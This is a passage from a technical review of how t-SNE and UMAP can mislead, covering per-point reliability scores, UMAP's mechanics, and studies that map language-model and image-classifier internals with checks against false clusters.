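| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| A cell's type predicted from its 10 nearest neighbours in the plot | over 90% correct | under 62% correct |
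| Original neighbours that are still neighbours in the plot | 15% to 40% | under 5% |

t-SNE and UMAP also had silhouette scores more than 0.3 higher. Most of a cell's neighbours in the plot were therefore not its original nearest neighbours, but they were usually cells of the same type. The original studies had assigned the cell types by clustering, which could favour plots that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells of known types and reached the same conclusions.

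The two groups disagree about whether plotting loses information about cell type. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours predicted its label less well in two dimensions than in many dimensions. Lause and colleagues found that neighbours in t-SNE and UMAP plots predicted the label at least as well as neighbours in the original data. The studies used different datasets and different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10), so both results may be correct.

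They also interpret high silhouette scores differently. The clusters had much higher scores in the plots than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving. But we would also expect higher scores if t-SNE exaggerates weak clusters. Adding a constant to the squared distances doesn't change t-SNE's output, so a high score in the plot cannot show whether that constant was noise.

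Lause and colleagues agree with Chari and Pachter that the plots distort distances, that they should not be used for further calculation, and that researchers should check any finding in the original data. But they recommend the plots for forming hypotheses, such as whether two groups are separable. Chari and Pachter reply in effect that researchers cannot know in advance which features of a plot to trust, and are likely to tune the settings until the plot shows what they expected. They prefer to test each question directly in the original data.

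They also warn against using a plot to confirm clusters that an algorithm has found. Standard software often gives the clustering algorithm and the plotting method the same nearest-neighbour graph, so the two tend to agree even if the graph is wrong. The same would happen with a network's activations.

### Scoring individual points

A plot can be accurate in one place and misleading in another, so several groups have developed scores for individual points.

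*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) tests whether a plot preserves each point's neighbourhood. For each point, scDEED correlates the distances to its nearest neighbours before and after plotting, then compares the result with what shuffled data produce. It classes a point as dubious if its neighbourhood is preserved no better than chance. The user can then choose the perplexity that gives the fewest dubious points. The method is less suited to finding a false gap, since the points on either side may keep most of their neighbours.

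In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024), Liu, Ma and Zhong look for such gaps by moving one input at a time while holding the rest of the plot still. In a test with two overlapping clusters, they moved an input steadily from one centre to the other. Its plotted position jumped across the gap when the input went from 47 to 48 per cent of the way.

They explain the jump by considering an input about halfway between two equal clusters, which t-SNE has plotted far apart at θ and −θ. The force on the input's plotted point y is approximately

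$$\frac{y_\parallel-y_\perp}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}+\frac{\varepsilon\,\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

Here $y_\parallel$ is the part of y along the line between the clusters, $y_\perp$ is the part perpendicular to it, and ε is positive if the input is slightly more similar to the first cluster and negative if slightly more similar to the second. The first term pushes the point away from the middle, towards whichever cluster is nearer. The second determines which way a point at the exact midpoint will go. An ambiguous input therefore ends up with one cluster or the other, and the gap between them stays empty.

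The perturbation score measures how close an input is to such a jump. Liu and colleagues move the input a set distance in both directions along each of the three strongest principal components and record the largest change in its plotted position.

They tested the score on a ResNet-18 image network trained on CIFAR-10. They plotted its activations for CIFAR-10 test images together with photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside the clusters for deer, lorries and cars. A reader would take them for ordinary members of those classes, although their original activations resembled those of both the class members and the other textures. In these three clusters, a randomly chosen texture had a higher perturbation score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image about 75 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. The score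 also correlated with the network's uncertainty about each image, at between 0.49 and 0.64. The score is a useful warning, but it would miss many misplaced images.

A second score, the singularity score, detects the small false clusters that appear when the perplexity is too low. It measures how far a plotted point would move after a tiny change in its input. Liu and colleagues compute it from the second derivatives of the t-SNE loss. They recommend raising the perplexity if high scores are scattered at random over the plot, and stopping at about the point where the highest scores no longer fall quickly. For a set of 421 mouse stem cells, this gave a perplexity of 25, while one version of scDEED's rule gave 3.

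Both scores rely on the assumption that changing one input barely affects the rest of the plot. Liu and colleagues found that adding a point moved the others by only 3 to 7 per cent of the plot's overall size, for datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points. However, they started the second run from the positions in the first plot, which makes a small change more likely. The assumption can also fail badly, as it did when Bergam and colleagues added a point at the mean. The perturbation score is also slow to compute. An exact calculation took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 images, though approximations reduce this to about 40 minutes.

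Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, use labels to score the graph of affinities between points before t-SNE or UMAP draws the plot. A point's precision is the share of its affinity that goes to points with the same label. Its recall is the share of points with its label that it is linked to. A stricter version of recall counts only direct links, and a looser one also counts indirect links through other points with the same label.

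In a test with three separate clusters of 50 points, t-SNE at a perplexity of 2 broke each cluster into fragments. Precision was perfect but recall was very low, meaning the graph lacked links within the clusters. At a perplexity of 68, precision and both versions of recall were perfect. At 149, precision fell to 0.37 because most of the affinity went to points in other clusters.

Scoring the graph separately from the plot helps locate the source of an error. When van der Hoorn and colleagues used UMAP to plot 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain, one class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. Recall showed that the class was fully connected in the graph, so the drawing step must have split it. In a second run with the same settings, the class appeared in one piece.

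This method depends on the labels, which may not match any clusters in the data. In recordings of six human activities, the graph suggested only about three groups. The method also cannot measure how far apart the clusters are, because the graph does not contain that information.

Apart from the perturbation score, these checks change little or not at all when a constant is added to every squared distance. Precision, recall and the singularity score depend only on the affinities and the plot, so they would be identical for the blood cells and their impostor. scDEED uses the distances themselves, but its correlations should change little because the order of the distances stays the same. A researcher can measure how strong a cluster is by computing its silhouette score from the original activations, and can report the score beside the plot.

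## UMAP maps of language-model internals

UMAP can mislead in much the same ways as t-SNE. Two recent studies of language models relied on it but tested their maps, one by changing the settings and the other by repeating the procedure. In a third study, of image classifiers, the clusters that should appear were known in advance.

### How UMAP draws a map

Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville introduced the method in *UMAP* (2018). It starts by finding the k nearest neighbours of every point, where k is the setting called n_neighbors. Each point i gets a link to each of its neighbours j, with the weight

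$$v_{j|i}=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\;d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points i and j, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm chooses the width $\sigma_i$ so that the k weights add up to $\log_2 k$.

If k is 4 and a point's neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, their weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which add up to the required 2. Neighbours at distances of 101, 102, 103 and 104 would get the same weights, because subtracting $\rho_i$ removes the extra 100. Adding a constant to every distance therefore doesn't change the graph, much as adding one to every squared distance doesn't affect t-SNE. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, so even a remote outlier has a strong link to some other point.

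Two points can give their shared link different weights, which UMAP combines into one:

$$v_{ij}=v_{j|i}+v_{i|j}-v_{j|i}\,v_{i|j}$$

Weights of 0.54 and 0.30, for example, become 0.68. The similarity of two plotted points $y_i$ and $y_j$ follows a different formula:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b}}$$

With a and b both equal to 1, this is the function that t-SNE uses. UMAP moves the plotted points to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

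$$\sum_{i<j}\left[v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}}+(1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}\right]$$

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Computing the push for every pair would be slow, so the software uses a few randomly chosen points at a time, which is one reason two runs differ. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray discuss this shortcut, called negative sampling, in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021).

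The n_neighbors setting controls how many nearest neighbours UMAP links each point to. If it is low, the neighbours of every point in a group of similar points can all be in the same group. If no outside point has a neighbour in the group either, the group has no links to the rest of the graph and appears as an island, even if the gap in the data is small. A high setting adds links between more distant points and tends to merge small groups.

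The other main setting, min_dist, changes the drawing but not the graph. It sets a and b so that the similarity of two plotted points stays near 1 until they are about min_dist apart. Lower values pack linked points more tightly.

*In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) notes that UMAP assumes the data lie evenly over a curved surface. Dense and sparse regions can therefore look about equally dense in the plot. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) credits UMAP with preserving global structure better than t-SNE. But UMAP's neighbor graph does not record how far apart two unlinked groups are, so the distance between clusters in the plot is weak evidence of their distance in the data.

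### The rainbow serpent

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to follow a small language model through training. The model is a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens.

The data matrix has 16 columns, one per attention head, and 260,000 rows. Each row represents a token and the text before it. The researchers took 20,000 tokens from each of 13 collections, including computer code, patents, court opinions and emails.

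The cells do not contain activations. Each contains a susceptibility, which measures how the loss on one token responds to changes in one head. The loss is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. To estimate a susceptibility, Wang and colleagues make many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that do little harm overall. In simplified notation, they then compute

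$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(\Delta L,\;\ell-L\right)$$

where ΔL is the rise in average loss due to changes in that head, ℓ is the loss on the token and L is the average loss. If the changes that harm the model overall also make this token especially hard to predict, χ is negative, and Wang and colleagues say that the head expresses the token. If χ is positive, they say that the head suppresses it. Two tokens are close together in the matrix if the 16 heads affect them in similar ways.

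With n_neighbors at 45 and min_dist at 0.1, the map of the trained model is a long, thin shape, coloured by eight types of token, such as numbers, word endings and spaces. Wang and colleagues call it the rainbow serpent. Tokens that most heads express lie towards the tail, and tokens that most heads suppress lie at the other end. Word endings run along the back. The belly consists of induction tokens, which the model can predict because the same pair of tokens appeared earlier, like the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat".

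The map changed over training as follows.

| Training step | Appearance of the map |
|---|---|
| 900 | Thin body with the colours mixed |
| 9,000 | Colours still mixed, but a cluster of spacing tokens has broken away |
| 17,500 | Thicker body with coloured stripes; the cluster has joined the tail end |
| 49,900 | Striped body; the cluster has also joined on the other side and forms a fin |

The "spacing fin" contains spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. Tokens further out in the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, but they have not worked out how it works.

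### What a sweep of settings can't exclude

Wang and colleagues looked for false patterns by redrawing the map with n_neighbors values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000. For the highest value, they plotted an eighth of the points with n_neighbors set to 1,000. They dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every plot. Varying min_dist from 0 to 0.5 made little difference.

This is a strict test for the small false clusters that low settings can produce, but it probably also discards some real groups. A group of a few hundred tokens may merge into its surroundings when each point has thousands of neighbours. Even 8,000 neighbours are only 3 per cent of the points, so every plot in the sweep is based on fairly local structure.

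The sweep cannot reveal anything that stays the same at every setting. Adding a constant to all distances leaves the graph unchanged whatever the value of n_neighbors, so no setting would show how weak or strong a separation is. Wang and colleagues estimated the susceptibilities from four chains of 100 random draws, and errors in those estimates affect every plot because all the plots use the same matrix.

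PCA provides better evidence for the shape of the body. The first component explains 95.2 per cent of the variance in the trained model and the second 2.6 per cent, so the cloud of points is about six times as long as it is thick. A featureless Gaussian cloud with the same proportions would probably also look like a long body, so the serpent's outline is evidence of little beyond this elongation. The thickening is more informative. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. Earlier studies using other methods found that the heads responsible for induction develop at around this time, and the second component depends strongly on those heads.

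The fin is harder to confirm. It disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens form a dense cluster inside the body. Wang and colleagues infer that later components separate it. If so, one of the most visible parts of the map comes from components that hold only 1.6 per cent of the variance. The fin could still be important, because features that a network depends on can account for little of the variance. The researchers also found, without using UMAP, that the average susceptibilities change with the number of preceding spaces. But this may be because long runs of spaces are easy to predict, and the map cannot show whether the fin reflects predictability or counting.

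Three more models with different random seeds also produced a serpent with a fin, but only one of them matched the main model in having the spacing tokens break away from the body first. The evidence that this breakaway holds across UMAP settings is also narrower, because the only test that Wang and colleagues report specifically for it raised n_neighbors from 45 to 125. The agreement between seeds rules out an accident of one training run, but the pattern could still come from the text or the tokeniser, which all four models shared. The earliest map is from step 900, so it is also unknown what an untrained model's map would look like.

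### Repeated runs on GPT-2 and LLaMA

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) maps activations in two larger language models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, as they process passages from old books. (The paper calls the first model GPT-2 Large but describes 12 blocks of layers, which matches the smallest GPT-2.) Each block contains an attention component and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. The researchers recorded what each component in the middle blocks added to the running total that passes through the network.

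LLaMA alone produced about 5.8 million vectors, too many for UMAP, so Ning and colleagues fitted the map to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors and then used it to place 500,000 others. They measured distance by the angle between vectors, so very large activations could not dominate the map.

In both models, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs occupied separate regions of the UMAP plots. The separation appeared every time the researchers repeated the procedure. It also appeared in PCA plots, with and without scaling the vectors to the same length. The PCA plots show vectors averaged over many passages, which removes much of the scatter and can make groups look more distinct. The UMAP plots show individual vectors, so averaging cannot explain the separation there.

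The GPT-2 maps were very stable in other respects, but some of the LLaMA maps had a few points so far from the rest that everything else shrank into a small area. Of the six runs that Ning and colleagues show, three had no outliers, two had moderate outliers and one had extreme outliers. When they fitted the map to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000, extreme outliers appeared nearly every time.

To find the cause, they examined 15 of the 64 LLaMA passages in one map and found outliers in two. In a passage from a book of recipes, the only outlier among 90,068 vectors was for a full stop. The other passage had 137 outliers, all from one attention component and all for characters used to draw tables. The recipe outlier and one of the table outliers pointed in nearly perpendicular directions (cosine similarity 0.08), but UMAP plotted them almost on top of each other, so a reader would have taken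 them for members of one group.

Ning and colleagues ruled out one possible cause, vectors of almost zero length, whose direction would be meaningless. It made no difference whether they fitted and plotted the same vectors or different ones, and a day of adjusting the settings did not solve the problem. Their best guess is that a few rare vectors cause it, which a larger sample is more likely to include. If there were 30 such vectors among the 5.8 million, a sample of 100,000 would have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 500,000 would have a 93 per cent chance. But if any of the 138 outliers in the two passages could cause the problem, the smaller sample would have a 91 per cent chance of including one, and most of the smaller fits should have gone wrong as well.

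Another possibility is that the larger sample contains enough similar outliers to form a group cut off from the rest of the graph. A random sample of 100,000 vectors would include about 2 of the 137 table outliers, which would have to link to other kinds of vector. A random sample of 500,000 would include about 12, and similar tables in other passages could supply more, so the outliers could fill most or all of one another's neighbour lists. Raising n_neighbors in proportion to the sample size would test this explanation.

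The separation between attention and MLP outputs appears in repeated runs, so it does not depend on UMAP's random choices. But training may not have produced it. Attention mixes information from many tokens while an MLP works on one at a time, so even random weights might give the two kinds of output different geometry. Ning and colleagues did not map an untrained model, so they can't rule this out.

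### Hand-drawn clusters with a known answer

Neither language-model study had a correct map to compare with its own. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, came closer to having one because they trained image classifiers on data with a misleading clue. In one artificial dataset, the task was to classify a small square as dark or bright, but the classifier learned to use the brightness of the background, which gave the same answer in 98 per cent of the training images.

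Their maps show explanations of decisions, not raw activations. For each image, they calculated how much different parts of the input, or of a hidden layer, contributed to the classifier's decision. They then built a graph linking images with similar contributions and reduced it to a few coordinates. Images with the clue should form one cluster and those without it another.

Delzer and Bender tried four standard clustering algorithms on these coordinates. The resulting clusters almost never matched the true groups well enough to be useful, though DBSCAN occasionally worked. Delzer and Bender did better by plotting the coordinates with t-SNE and UMAP and outlining the clusters by hand. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for the smaller group in each class.

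| Misleading clue | Class | Images in the smaller group | Images in the hand-drawn cluster | Correctly included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | Dark square | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Background brightness | Bright square | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Watermark on a face | Not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Watermark on a face | Smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Colour cast of a tissue image | Cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 |
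| Size of an ovarian follicle | Early stage | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Size of an ovarian follicle | Growing | 114 | 145 | 92 |

In the first five rows, the other group in the class had 490 images. A random sample of 30 faces from the "not smiling" class would include about 0.6 of the 10 exceptions on average. The cluster included 6, which is far better than chance, even though four-fifths of its faces were not exceptions. The clue in the follicle data was natural rather than planted.

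The method failed on more complex clues. When the clue to blond hair was a person's gender, Delzer and Bender found no usable clusters, and the plots often grouped the faces by background colour. In one set of tissue images, the most obvious cluster consisted of pictures partly covered by a black bar. The researchers were not looking for these clusters, but the clusters were not necessarily false, because background colour and the black bar both happened to be linked to the classes in the sample.

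UMAP and t-SNE usually agreed on whether the groups were separate. UMAP tended to draw sharper gaps, but it also split the larger group into several pieces, which could make it look as if the classifier used more strategies than it did. t-SNE more often showed a gradual change from one value of the clue to the other. For the squares, explanations from a middle layer of the network gave two fairly clear groups, while those from a later layer broke the larger group into fragments.

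The comparison is somewhat biased towards the human eye. Delzer and Bender knew the true labels, tried many settings and layers, and could recognise a good map. They doubt that someone who didn't know the clue would reach the same result. A fairer test would give the plots to people who had not seen the labels and also run the clustering algorithms on the plotted points.

### Controls with untrained networks

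*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without proper correction found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that researchers should test their analyses of neural networks in the same way, by running the whole analysis on a system that cannot contain what they are looking for.

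As an example, it passes 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Some principal components of the activations still correlate significantly with whether a review is positive. Many such correlations arise by chance because so many components are tested. With 12 layers and 50 components per layer, about 30 of the 600 tests would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes this problem. However, a linear probe also classifies the reviews better than chance, because different words produce different activations even in an untrained model.

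Words of one kind could cluster in a UMAP map of an untrained model for the same reason. To check for this, a researcher can feed the same text to the trained model and to a copy with random weights, then count how many of each vector's nearest neighbours are of the same kind in each model. It is better to count neighbours among the original vectors than to compare the plots, since two UMAP runs can differ for other reasons. For the GPT-2 and LLaMA maps, this would show whether training increased the separation between attention and MLP outputs.

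The paper lists cheaper controls as well, but some of them tell a researcher little about a map:

- **Shuffled labels** test whether the colours on a map are grouped more than chance would group them. They leave the points where they are, so they cannot show that training produced the clusters.
- **Random rotations** of the activations leave UMAP's graph unchanged, so any map would pass.
- **Resetting one block** to random weights shows whether a pattern depends on what that block learned.
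- **Partly trained models** show when a pattern appears, as in the maps of the serpent.

With 20 random networks as controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

This control is even more important for maps of sparse-autoencoder features, where each point represents a direction that the autoencoder learned. Wang and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Li and colleagues (2025) on the geometry of these features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. A cluster of features that all respond to place names, for example, could therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model learned about places.

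These maps may also be unusually sensitive to small changes. When a layer has more features than dimensions, the features cannot all be at right angles to each other, but many pairs may be close to it. The distances between those features would then be nearly equal, and Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP drew very different plots from nearly equal distances. To check a cluster of features, a researcher could train a second autoencoder on the same model and a third on a copy with random weights. In the original space, the cluster's features should be close together for both autoencoders trained on the real model, and closer than comparable features from the random copy.
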